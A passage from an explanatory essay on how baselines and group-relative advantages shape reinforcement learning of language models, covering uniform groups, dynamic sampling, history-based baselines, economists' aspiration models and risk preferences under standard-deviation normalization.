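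Even when many groups are uniform, the average update over all groups still follows the gradient of expected reward if the program only subtracts the mean. A question that the model gets right 95 percent of the time has a small gradient with any baseline, because there is little left to gain. Uniform groups do waste computing time, since generating answers took about half of each training step in Le and colleagues' runs. They also leave fewer groups that contribute to each update, which makes the updates noisier.

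When there are few training prompts, groups with uniform scores can apparently prevent learning altogether. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 prompts that showed no learning, and a later one on 1,000 prompts that did. The likely explanation is that a model under a safety instruction often refuses a harmful request in all eight responses, so they score alike and give no reward signal. The same would happen if all eight were unsafe, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model would still affect training. The paper doesn't report how many groups were uniform, so this explanation remains a guess.

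### Throwing uniform groups away

The standard remedy is dynamic sampling, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The program samples 16 answers to each question, discards every uniform group, and draws more questions until the batch contains only mixed groups. When the researchers added dynamic sampling to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of their five changes. They added it last, so the result doesn't show what dynamic sampling would do on its own.

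Filtering out groups whose responses all score alike doesn't change the direction of the average update, as long as the program replaces each discarded question with a newly drawn one instead of sampling new responses to the same question. These groups contribute zeros to the average, so removing them only makes the update larger. If a fifth of the groups have mixed scores, filtering makes the average update five times as large.

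*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling biases training toward questions of medium difficulty. Dynamic sampling does drop very hard and very easy questions more often, but they would have contributed nothing in the rounds where it drops them. As the paper points out, though, the filter doesn't produce a signal on hard questions, so *Reinforce-Ada* generates more answers to them.

Experimental results differ on how much dynamic sampling helps. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. The paper suggests that the filter may remove correct responses and leave inferior ones to compete. That explanation doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which discards whole groups, not individual responses, so something else probably caused the decline.

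Dynamic sampling can also take a lot of computation. If 80 percent of groups are uniform, the program has to generate about five times as many answers. At the start of Le and colleagues' larger run, the model solved only about 2 percent of the problems in a batch, and filling a batch with mixed groups took roughly 50 times as many answers.

Zheng and colleagues reduced this extra computation by predicting which questions to skip. More than 90 percent of the questions that produced a uniform group in one pass through the data had also done so in an earlier pass. But about 20 percent of the questions that had once produced a uniform group later produced a mixed one, so their program skips questions with past uniform groups only some of the time. It cut total training time by up to half compared with dynamic sampling, without reducing accuracy.

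### A bias in the groups that remain

Filtering can also bias the remaining advantages. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the group-relative advantage, which is the reward r minus the group mean, with the advantage against the true success rate, r − p. Their main theorem covers right-or-wrong rewards and advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation. Among mixed groups, the group-relative advantage is on average too low when p is below one half, exact when p is one half, and too high when p is above one half.

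The cause is a shift in the group mean. A hard question produces a mixed group only when the model has some luck, so the mean of its mixed groups overstates how well the model does:

average group mean in mixed groups = (p − p^K) / (1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K)

With eight answers per group and a success rate of 0.1, groups that contain both successes and failures have an average success rate of 0.176. On an easy question, the average for these mixed groups is lower than the true success rate, because they are the groups that happened to include a failure.

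Yang and colleagues also calculated how often the error occurs, for groups of two to eight answers and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. In mixed groups, the probability that the advantage is too low is above 0.63 for questions with a success rate below 0.5, and above 0.78 for those below 0.25. Below 0.125 the advantage is always too low, since at least one in eight answers is right in any mixed group of up to eight. For easy questions, the advantage is too high with the same probabilities when the success rate is above 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

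It follows, they conclude, that right answers to hard questions get too little credit and wrong answers to easy questions too little penalty. Their formulas give these average advantages for a question with a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight:

| | Against the true success rate | Group-relative, all groups | Group-relative, mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
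| Wrong answer | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.17 |

A right answer to a hard question gets too little credit because it is counted in the average it is compared with, which RLOO avoids. In groups of eight, this shrinks the advantages on every question to seven eighths of what RLOO would give, so by itself it can't make a model neglect the hard ones. Discarding groups in which every response scores alike adds almost nothing to the shortfall, because a right answer to a hard question is hardly ever in such a group.

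Yang and colleagues state that the bias appears only when averaging over mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. Over all groups, the group mean equals the success rate on average, so the baseline is unbiased. The title of their paper therefore overstates the theorem. Their remedy, which adjusts advantages using a record of the model's past accuracy, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7. But it gives extra weight to right answers on hard questions, which may help whether or not it corrects an error.

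### Learning from unanimous answers

Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, uses uniform groups instead of discarding them. If all the answers are right, it makes every token in them more likely, with the largest changes where the model was most uncertain about what to write next. If all are wrong, it makes every token less likely, but penalizes the uncertain ones less so that the model can revisit those choices. The table gives accuracy averaged over their six mathematics benchmarks.

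| Method | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1 | 49.9 |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling, same number of updates | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9 | 55.1 |

Dynamic sampling used 2.5 times as many answers as GRPO on the smaller model and 5.3 times as many on the larger one, where it brought no gain. RL-ZVP used no more answers than GRPO. It also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, so it doesn't seem to have gained accuracy by making the answers less varied.

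An agent can learn only a limited amount from a group in which every answer is wrong. If p is the success rate, the average eligibility (the gradient of an answer's log-probability) is ∇p / p for right answers and −∇p / (1 − p) for wrong ones. When p is 1 percent, reinforcing a right answer therefore pushes toward success 99 times as strongly, on average, as penalizing a wrong one. Making a wrong answer less likely mostly shifts probability to other wrong answers, which may still help exploration but gives very little information about where the right answer is.

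A teacher model can supply good responses when the group has none. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared RL-ZVP with ReLIFT, which adds training on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions. For a model with 0.8 billion parameters, RL-ZVP averaged 29.0 on text benchmarks and 45.8 on image benchmarks, while ReLIFT averaged 28.1 and 46.9. Before training, the model scored 25.2 and 41.0. The teacher's solutions had no clear advantage in these results.

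*Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models only on uniform groups and found that its method of scoring individual tokens beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 percent on average. *EchoRL* focuses on groups in which every answer is correct, arguing that their growing share caps performance. Other methods try to make groups less uniform. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) samples more randomly on questions that have stopped producing a signal, and *ThinkPrior* (2026) estimates difficulty before training to pick questions likely to produce mixed groups. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) starts with a few answers per question, then generates more where the rewards vary most. It reached its target accuracy in mathematics with up to 2.3 times fewer answers.

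### Rewarding the least bad response

The baseline can hide how poor a group is even when its rewards differ. If one group has rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and another has 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the means are 0.125 and 0.825. In both groups the third response has an advantage of 0.075 and the others −0.025, so the program reinforces the response that scored 0.2 as strongly as the one that scored 0.9.

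Reinforcing the best response in a poor group is often harmless. *RLP* (2025) trains a model to write a short thought before predicting the next piece of text, and rewards the thought by how much it improves the prediction. Early in training, all four thoughts in a group may make the prediction worse, and the least harmful one still becomes more likely. *RLP* calls this "not pathological" because the expected reward rises and later thoughts are compared with a higher average. A response that scores 0.2, for example, no longer has a positive advantage once the average reaches 0.2.

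Training can favor a mediocre response at first when better ones are too rare to appear in most groups. Suppose a model gives a response worth 0.1 on 60 percent of attempts, one worth 0.2 on 39 percent, and one worth 0.9 on 1 percent. Only about 4 percent of groups of four contain the best response. If every response has its own adjustable score, the average push on that score is the response's probability times its advantage, which is 0.021 for the response worth 0.2 and 0.008 for the best one. The mediocre response gains faster at first. The best response eventually overtakes it, but training may end long before then. If the model never gives the best response, it cannot learn it by training on its own groups.

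A fault also goes uncorrected when every response in the group shares it. If the grader deducts 0.7 from each response in the poor group for inventing a source, and those responses would otherwise have scored the same as the good group's, the deduction cancels out, just as adding 100 to every reward would. An absolute baseline of 0.5 would make all four responses less likely, but if the model invents sources on nearly every attempt at this question, most of the lost probability would go to other responses with invented sources. To learn to avoid the fault, the model needs at least an occasional response without it, either on this question or on a similar one from which the learning can carry over.

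### Setting a floor under the baseline

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoRPO* that a failed response should never have a positive advantage. They trained a model to judge pairs of solutions to mathematics or coding problems, rating each solution from −2 (surely wrong) to 2 (surely right). The reward was 1 or 0.5 if the model rated the correct solution higher, −1 for a tie or a small mistake, and −2 for a large mistake. In a typical batch from early in GRPO training, 18 percent of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

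Their method uses the group mean or a threshold, here 0, as the baseline, whichever is higher. With rewards of −2, −2, −1 and −2, the group mean is −1.75 and the third response has an advantage of 0.75. With the threshold as the baseline, its advantage is −1 and the others' is −2, so all four become less likely. Once the model does well enough for the mean to exceed 0, the method is the same as GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, averaged over 16 attempts.

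| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that the floor improves generalization. The evidence is thin, since the gains on the unfamiliar subject were 1.5 and 0.2 points and the losses on the familiar one were 1.6 and 1.5. It is also not obvious that GRPO's behavior was a mistake. A slightly wrong rating is better than a confidently wrong one, and the reward was designed to reflect that.

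The floor probably works much like the raised baselines in Chung and colleagues' bandits, by making the agent slower to settle on its current behavior. It is most useful where a partial score doesn't represent real progress, for example when a grader gives points for a confident but useless answer. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026), which replaces scores with rankings within the group, adds a similar safeguard because the best-ranked answer may still be wrong.

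### Is this complacency?

When every response in a group is correct, each has an advantage of zero, which leaves the policy unchanged. This fits the prediction that learning stops when results match the baseline. The model does not ease off as a complacent person does when satisfied, because an unchanged policy answers the question as well as before. The updates also stop when every response is wrong, though Simon's decision-maker, who stops at a good enough option, would still be searching.

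When a model always gets the highest reward, the baseline isn't what stops it from learning. No change could raise its reward, so training on raw rewards would also produce an average update of zero. If its answers could still be better, the problem is a grader that can't tell good answers from excellent ones.

A model that gets no updates from a question because its responses all score alike is better described as stalled than complacent, and stalling is much less serious after success than after failure. Updates from other questions still change the model's weights and can make it worse at something it had mastered. If its success rate on a question slips from 100 to 95 percent, about a third of its groups of eight will contain both successes and failures, and updates from that question will resume. A model that always fails at a question starts learning from it again only if it succeeds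 by luck, picks up a relevant skill from other questions, or gets help from outside the group.

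## Baselines that follow past results

Unlike a group-relative baseline, a baseline built from earlier results can give a single response an advantage. If an agent has usually failed at a question and now succeeds, it gets a positive advantage because it did better than its past results. The drawback is that those results come from earlier versions of the agent.

### How far the average lags

The running-average baseline follows the rule

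b ← b + β(r − b)

This is the earlier formula rearranged, with β in place of γ. When β = 0.1, each response closes, on average, a tenth of the gap between the baseline and the agent's current average reward.

Suppose training moves on to harder questions and the average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.6. After n more responses, the baseline is on average 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ. A response with a reward of 0.65 is now better than average, but such responses still get a negative advantage for about the first 18 responses after the change. If the average instead rises from 0.6 to 0.9, a response with a reward of 0.8 is now worse than average, but such responses still get a positive advantage for about the first 11.

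| Responses since the change | Baseline after the fall | Advantage of a response worth 0.65 | Baseline after the rise | Advantage of a response worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −0.250 | 0.600 | +0.200 |
| 5 | 0.777 | −0.127 | 0.723 | +0.077 |
| 10 | 0.705 | −0.055 | 0.795 | +0.005 |
| 20 | 0.636 | +0.014 | 0.864 | −0.064 |

The agent still learns the right lesson on average during these delays, because the baseline is off by the same amount for every response. Just after the fall, a response worth 0.55 has an advantage of −0.35, so training discourages it more than the one worth 0.65. The lag leaves the baseline too low after an improvement, which can make the agent settle sooner, and too high after a setback, which can make it explore longer, as in Chung and colleagues' bandits.

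A smaller β makes the baseline steadier but slower to follow changes in the average reward. If right-or-wrong rewards average 0.6, the baseline fluctuates by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.11 when β is 0.1 and 0.035 when β is 0.01, but the second baseline takes ten times as long to catch up after a change. If the agent improves steadily, neither baseline catches up, and each stays below the current average by the improvement per response divided by β.

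### One average for all prompts

*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean of all earlier rewards, across all prompts, as its baseline. Old rewards count as much as recent ones, so the baseline lags behind a model that is improving. If the model's success rate climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 during training, the baseline ends at about 0.5.

When a single average is the baseline for every prompt, an answer's advantage also reflects how easy the prompt is, not just how good the answer is. Suppose a model meets two questions equally often, one that it gets right 90 percent of the time and one that it gets right 10 percent of the time, and the baseline is 0.5. That baseline is low for the easy question and high for the hard one, so answers to them have average advantages of 0.4 and −0.4. Most updates therefore make whatever the model did on the easy question more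 likely and whatever it did on the hard one less likely. These effects cancel on average, but they add noise. The mean squared advantage is 0.25 on each question, compared with 0.09 if each had its own average as the baseline.

Chen and colleagues' method needs only one answer per prompt. It multiplies the advantage at each token by a weight, which is larger when knowing the rest of the answer and its grade would have changed the model's prediction of that token. They point out that these weights depend on the sampled answer, so the invariance proof doesn't cover them and the baseline may not cancel on average. The table gives each run's best scores from four checkpoints, in percent. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks.

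| Qwen3 model | Mathematics: GRPO | Mathematics: past average | Code: GRPO | Code: past average | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: past average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 37.8 | 38.9 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 38.7 | 30.6 |
| 4 billion | 60.1 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 37.2 | 68.2 | 61.7 |
| 8 billion | 63.1 | 65.7 | 40.7 | 38.9 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

With the largest model, the new method trained between 1.2 and 2.3 times as fast as GRPO. On ALFWorld, almost half of the gradients recorded in GRPO's two larger runs were zero and none of the new method's were, yet GRPO did better. Getting an update from every response apparently doesn't guarantee learning more. Each figure comes from a single training run, though, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the baseline without the token weights.

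### A separate record for each prompt

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO; Xu and Ding, 2025) keeps a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt, based on counts of successes and failures. Before adding a new result, SPO shrinks both counts, and shrinks them more if the model's behaviour has changed a lot since it last answered that prompt.

Suppose the counts are 2 successes and 6 failures, and the model now succeeds. The program uses the old estimate of 0.25 as the baseline, so the advantage is 0.75. If the model has hardly changed, the new estimate is 3/9, or about 0.33. If the model has changed enough that the program halves the old counts, the new estimate is (1 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.40. The effective β is about 0.11 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

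Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B with SPO and with GRPO, letting it run Python code while it worked, and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics with 32 answers per problem. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 56.0 percent with SPO and 55.7 with GRPO. The most common of the 32 answers was right for 63.8 percent of problems with SPO and 60.4 with GRPO, so SPO mainly made the model more consistent. In the GRPO run, the share of samples in uniform groups rose from about 60 to over 80 percent.

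SPO also uses its records to decide how often the model practises each question. It samples questions with a weight of √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the estimated success rate. A question the model solves half the time has a weight of 0.55, while one with a record of only failures has a weight of 0.05 and comes up an eleventh as often. Unlike the baseline, this weighting changes the training objective. It favours questions of medium difficulty, whereas GRPO's division by the spread favours very easy and very hard ones. Of all the parts of SPO, the weighting most resembles giving up, because the model makes fewer further attempts at questions it has repeatedly failed.

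*Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) uses the same record of past results for a training stage with only one response per problem and therefore no group to average.

### History as a measure of difficulty

Yang and colleagues, whose correction for the bias in mixed groups came up earlier, keep the group mean as the baseline and use history to decide how much each advantage counts. They maintain a "difficulty anchor", a running average of the model's accuracy on whole batches. Its β is the standard deviation of the anchor's own recent values, so it moves faster when it has been moving. (An anchor that had stayed exactly still would never move again.)

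If a group's mean is below the anchor, the program treats the question as hard. It multiplies the advantages of right answers by e^M and those of wrong answers by e^(−M), where M is the gap between the group mean and the anchor. On easy questions it does the opposite. With an anchor of 0.5 and one right answer in eight, M is 0.375. The right answer's advantage grows from 0.875 to 1.27, and each wrong answer's shrinks from −0.125 to −0.086, leaving aside a constant factor. This has the same effect as lowering the baseline from 0.125 to 0.063 and enlarging the update by about a third, so the model shifts faster toward a rare right answer.

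The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average in mathematics by 2.2 points. Replacing its history-based anchor with one fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still raised the average by 1.3 to 1.6 points. More than half of the gain therefore came from treating hard and easy questions differently, and less than a point came from following past results.

### Kalman filters and reused answers

A Kalman filter tracks a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. It works like a running average whose β depends on how uncertain the current estimate is. *Kalman Filter Enhanced GRPO for Reinforcement Learning-Based Language Model Reasoning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced GRPO's group mean with such a filter. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 34.0 to 51.9 percent on the hardest third of one mathematics dataset, and from 18.6 to 20.9 percent on hard arithmetic.

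These gains are weak evidence about learning from history, because the program resets the filter for every prompt, so the filter only smooths over the 12 answers in one group, in an arbitrary order. The method also replaces GRPO's divisor with the square root of the filter's uncertainty. Under the filter's equations, that uncertainty depends on the chosen settings and the number of answers so far, but not on the rewards, so the new method drops spread normalization. With the published settings, the divisor is always below 0.1, while GRPO's is at least 0.28 in any group of 12 where every reward is 0 or 1 and both occur. Dividing by a smaller number gives larger advantages, which make the penalty for drifting from the starting model relatively weaker, and this could account for some of the improvement. *K-Score* (2026) instead applies a Kalman filter to the returns themselves, before methods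 such as PPO use them.

A baseline can also lag behind the model when a program reuses stored answers. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a system that trains models on operations research problems and reuses each answer for up to four updates. A correct answer becomes less exceptional as the model improves on its prompt, so the system recalculates the baseline under the current model before each reuse. It keeps dividing by the group's original spread of scores, because the spread shrinks as the model improves and dividing by a smaller number would amplify noise.

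### When the reference decides whether to stay

In all of these methods, the reference point only helps to calculate updates. Economists and sociologists have also built models in which a moving aspiration level decides whether an agent sticks with what it is doing. James March's 1988 simulations, which let aspirations follow results, are mainly about risk-taking. Ray, Mookherjee and colleagues (1996), in *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, used a rule simple enough to work through by hand:

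1. The agent repeats its last action and receives a payoff.
2. If the payoff reaches the aspiration level, the agent keeps the action. If not, it may switch, with a probability that depends on the shortfall.
3. The aspiration level moves a fraction h of the way towards the payoff.

The last step is the running-average rule again. Suppose one option always yields 0.9 and the other always yields 0.5, and the probability of switching equals the shortfall from the aspiration level. If that level is fixed (h = 0), long-run behaviour depends on its value.

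| Aspiration level | Behaviour | Share of time on the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Keeps whichever option it tried first | All or none |
| 0.7 | Leaves the worse option and keeps the better one | All, eventually |
| 1.0 | Keeps leaving both | 83% |
| 1.4 | Keeps leaving both, more often | 64% |

With an aspiration level of 1.4, the agent abandons the better option after half of its tries. A REINFORCE agent with a baseline of 1.4 would still move towards the better option on average, because it would penalize the worse one more. In the aspiration model, dissatisfaction drives the agent away from whatever it is doing, and the effects on the two options don't cancel out in this way.

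When the aspiration level moves, falling aspirations can lock in a poor result. For example, suppose an agent used to better payoffs has an aspiration level of 0.8 and is on an option that pays 0.5. Its shortfall starts at 0.3 and shrinks at every step as it gets used to the lower payoff. With h = 0.1, the agent has only a 4 percent chance of never switching. With h = 0.5, the chance is 51 percent, because its aspiration level falls to 0.5 before it tries anything else.

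Rising aspirations do no harm while the payoff is steady, because an agent on the better option may raise its aspirations towards 0.9 but never past it. They can do harm when payoffs vary. Suppose the better option pays 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise 0, which still averages 0.9. An agent whose aspiration level has risen to 0.9 will switch with a probability of 90 percent the first time the option pays 0. If it switches, it moves to the steady 0.5 with an aspiration level of 0.81. Its aspirations then fall towards 0.5, which makes it less likely to leave, and with h = 0.1 it has about a 3 percent chance of staying there for good. It will usually come back, but the better option will pay 0 again, and sooner or later the agent will switch and never return.

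Small disturbances can get an agent out of that trap. Ray and colleagues applied their rule to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the 1998 version, with Rajeeva Karandikar as first author, occasional random shocks also move the players' aspirations. If the shocks are rare and the aspirations adjust slowly enough, both players cooperate most of the time.

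Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin studied a single decision-maker in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000). In their model, letting aspirations follow payoffs can help, because it stops the agent from being dissatisfied with even the best option. But it also produces probability matching, a persistent error in which the agent divides its choices between the options when it should always choose the one more likely to pay off.

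Michael Macy and Andreas Flache were more pessimistic in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002). Their simulated players learned to cooperate only when their aspirations fell within a narrow range. Players with lower aspirations settled for a poor outcome, and those with higher aspirations were dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation. Letting aspirations adapt to experience didn't bring them into this range. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* reports something similar for simulated agents learning to coordinate. When aspirations could adapt, many agents' aspirations ended up above the range in which learning works, and those agents behaved at random.

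Adaptation can also end well. *The emergence of altruism as a social norm* models people who decide how much of a sum to give away while their expectations adapt to what they receive. Nearly all of these people end up giving about 30 percent and expecting about the same, whatever the speeds of learning and adaptation.

### What dissatisfaction buys

In the simulations by Dubey and colleagues, the reward itself included a gap from the agent's expectation, a gap from an aspiration level, or both. Only the expectation adjusted automatically to past results. The researchers chose the aspiration level by searching for the value that earned the most.

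In one test, an agent had to find food in a small grid with walls and earned 1 for every step it spent at the food. In another, the food moved every 1,250 steps. The table gives average earnings over a lifetime of 2,500 steps in the first test and 5,000 in the second.

| What the agent feels | Food stays put | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1,322 | 840 |
| Gap from expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
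| Gap from aspiration level | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both gaps | 2,067 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level helped because every empty square counted as a loss, so the agent moved on to squares it hadn't tried. The expectation helped most when the food moved. In a four-square version of the task, an agent that received only the plain reward learned to value the food square at 100, and it took a long time to unlearn this after the food had gone. An agent with both gaps valued the square at only 1.04 and soon left.

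In a larger grid, where food was harder to find, the aspiration level led the agent to avoid food. Reaching the food sent the agent to a random square or, in a simplified version, back to the start. Each visit to the start fell slightly short of the aspiration level, so the start's value kept falling until the agent took detours to avoid the food that would send it there. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life raised average earnings in the simplified grid from 132 to 145. Adding the expectation term also prevented the aversion, because when the agent expects a square to be bad, a reward of zero there counts as better than expected.

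Dubey and colleagues treat felt reward as a rough stand-in for happiness, and by that measure the best performers were usually somewhat unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be content on an empty square, so it would probably never find the food. In a bandit whose ten arms gave different rewards, a rising aspiration level increased earnings from 4,384 to 4,796. When the arms gave nearly the same reward, earnings were about 4,790 with or without a rising aspiration level, but with it, the typical reward of 0.96 fell about 2.5 short of the aspiration level. When the arms' values drifted constantly, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration level at every step. This earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for an agent using reward alone, but the agent's felt reward kept falling.

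Contentment drops partly by definition, since subtracting a positive number from every reward must lower the total unless behaviour improves enough to make up for it. Agents can also explore well without being dissatisfied. In the first bandit, a standard exploration method that favours arms the agent is still unsure about earned 4,876, more than any of the dissatisfied agents. When the aspiration level in a bandit is fixed, its benefit is algebraically the same as that of starting with high estimates of every arm. Dubey and colleagues tested high starting estimates and concluded that comparison cannot be reduced to them, but this case is an exception.

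### Complacency or endless striving

A moving reference makes an agent complacent when it both controls whether the agent tries anything new and falls to the level of a poor result before the agent has found a better one. Fast adaptation therefore raises the risk of complacency, as do mediocre but reliable options, which never prompt the agent to try something else.

An agent strives endlessly only if its reference point stays out of reach. An average of its own past results won't stay out of reach if those results are steady, because the average settles at the level the agent already gets. If the results vary, it can, because good spells raise the aspiration level and ordinary failures then disappoint. Otherwise the pressure has to come from outside, for example from a designer who keeps raising the target or from comparison with others. In a model by Dixon (2000), firms aspire to the average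 profit in the whole economy, which pushes the firms in each market towards collusion over the long run. Ray and Genicot, in *Aspirations and Inequality*, argue that aspirations moderately above a person's current standard of living encourage investment, while much higher ones can cause frustration and reduce it.

In REINFORCE, a baseline that follows past results doesn't make an agent hopeless or complacent, because it doesn't determine whether the agent explores. After a long run of failures, the baseline falls to zero, so the next success gets the largest possible advantage, 1. A person who has lost hope may stop trying, but the agent's low baseline makes it learn more from a lucky success. After a long run of successes, the baseline approaches 1, so further successes barely change the policy, which stays as good as it was. To produce complacency, a training program would have to use past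 results for something besides the baseline, as SPO does when it gives the model fewer chances at questions it has always failed.

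## Whether relative advantages make agents seek risk

People whose results fall short of a reference point may gamble to get back to it, as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did when they faced a loss. Subtracting a baseline doesn't teach an agent to do the same, even though a reward below the baseline gives a negative advantage, which resembles a loss. Other steps in common training methods do change how an agent treats risk.

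### A fair gamble

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. With a baseline of 0.9, the sure option has an advantage of −0.4, and the gamble has an advantage of 0.1 or −0.9, which also averages −0.4. With a baseline of 0.2, both options average 0.3. The two averages are equal whatever the baseline, so on average training doesn't teach the agent to prefer risk. REINFORCE uses the advantage directly, without the curved value function that leads people to gamble in prospect theory.

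A single training run can still drift toward one option by luck, as it can when two answers always earn the same reward.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the average result for this gamble, because a win is as far above the sure reward as a loss is below it. The division matters when a gamble is lopsided.

### Winning nine times out of ten

In a group of two answers, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives the better answer an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ. The agent therefore learns to score higher than the other answer as often as possible, which can conflict with earning a high average reward.

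Take two gambles, each against a sure 0.5. The disaster gamble pays 0.6 nine times in ten and otherwise −4. For a language model, this might be a drastic rewrite of a program that usually makes it slightly faster and occasionally breaks it. The jackpot gamble is the mirror image and pays 0.4 nine times in ten and otherwise 5. The advantages in the table are averages for the gamble in groups that contain one gamble and one sure answer. (When both answers gamble, their advantages cancel and leave the choice between gambling and safety unchanged.)

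| | Disaster gamble | Jackpot gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Share of comparisons in which it beats the sure 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| Average advantage without the division | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| Average advantage with the division | +0.8 | −0.8 |

Training without the division discourages the disaster gamble and encourages the jackpot gamble, as it should, but training with the division does the reverse. An agent that starts out mixing the disaster gamble with the sure option ends up always gambling, and its average reward falls to 0.14. An agent offered the jackpot gamble ends up choosing a sure 0.5 instead, although the gamble averages 0.86.

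The agent favours whatever comes out slightly ahead most of the time, however bad the rare exceptions are, so it doesn't seek risk in general. It would refuse lottery tickets, which nearly always lose, and also insurance, since going without usually saves the premium. Decision-makers in prospect theory give small probabilities too much weight, but an agent trained only on the signs of its advantages gives them too little. The overconfident predictions that Bereket and Leskovec found have the same cause.

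None of this can happen on a single question unless rewards are graded. If answers are only right or wrong, earning 1 or 0, a gamble is fully described by its chance of success, so the option with the higher average reward also wins more comparisons.

### More answers per group

The effect weakens slowly as groups get larger. The next table gives the average push toward gambling per answer (the advantage times the eligibility) when the program divides by the standard deviation. It assumes that the agent currently chooses the disaster gamble half the time.

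| Answers per group | Average push toward the disaster gamble |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.20 |
| 4 | +0.29 |
| 8 | +0.25 |
| 16 | +0.14 |
| 32 | +0.02 |
| 64 | −0.06 |
| Very many | −0.09 |

Only about a third of groups of eight contain a disaster. In the others, the gamble's reward is 0.1 higher, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small gap into full-sized advantages. A disaster makes the standard deviation much larger, which shrinks the disaster's own penalty. About 96 percent of groups of 64 contain at least one disaster, so the standard deviation differs less between good and bad groups, and the push toward the gamble turns negative.

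Even 64 answers aren't enough if the agent seldom gambles, because disasters are then rare again. By the same calculation, an agent trained in groups of 64 settles at choosing the disaster gamble about a quarter of the time. For the jackpot gamble every sign is reversed, so a quarter becomes a tipping point. Training makes the gamble more common if the agent starts above that rate and slowly removes it if the agent starts below, even though the gamble has a higher average reward than the sure option. This could matter for unusual approaches to a problem, which tend to be rare at first. Dropping the division avoids both errors at any group size, but lets a single −4 dominate an update.

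### Favouring the best results on purpose

Sometimes a designer wants an agent that takes chances. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a neural network to write mathematical formulas that fit a set of data. Only the best formula found during the search matters, so a thousand bad guesses cost nothing but computing time. Their objective is the average reward of the top fraction ε of the formulas. If R_ε is the reward that marks the bottom of that fraction, the gradient is

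E[(R − R_ε) ∇ log π | R ≥ R_ε]

The baseline here is a quantile of the rewards instead of their mean. The method is risk-seeking because it discards every sample below that threshold, so the agent never learns how bad its failures were. If it kept every sample and subtracted an independent estimate of the same quantile, the average update would follow expected reward as usual, so the quantile baseline alone does not cause the risk-seeking.

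Petersen and colleagues tested this on 12 standard problems, with 100 runs on each. The method recovered the exact formula in 83.6 percent of runs, compared with 46.7 percent for the same network trained on average reward. On the problem whose answer is the square root of x, the rates were 96 and 5 percent. As the designers intended, the method wrote worse formulas on average at the end of training on that problem, but the best formula it found was better.

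A related approach trains a model for its best result in k attempts. When rewards are right-or-wrong, this measure is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one policy earns 6 on average and another earns 5, but the best of two attempts averages 6 for the first and 7.5 for the second. This would happen if the first policy always earned 6 and the second earned 10 or 0 with equal probability. These objectives also rank the two lopsided gambles quite differently than the mean does.

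| What training maximizes | Sure 0.5 | Disaster gamble | Jackpot gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Best of two attempts | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Average of the top tenth | 0.50 | 0.60 | 5.00 |

An agent trained on either of the last two would prefer both gambles to the sure option. This is real risk-seeking, whereas comparing two answers by sign produces a preference for frequent wins.

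### Credit for being the best

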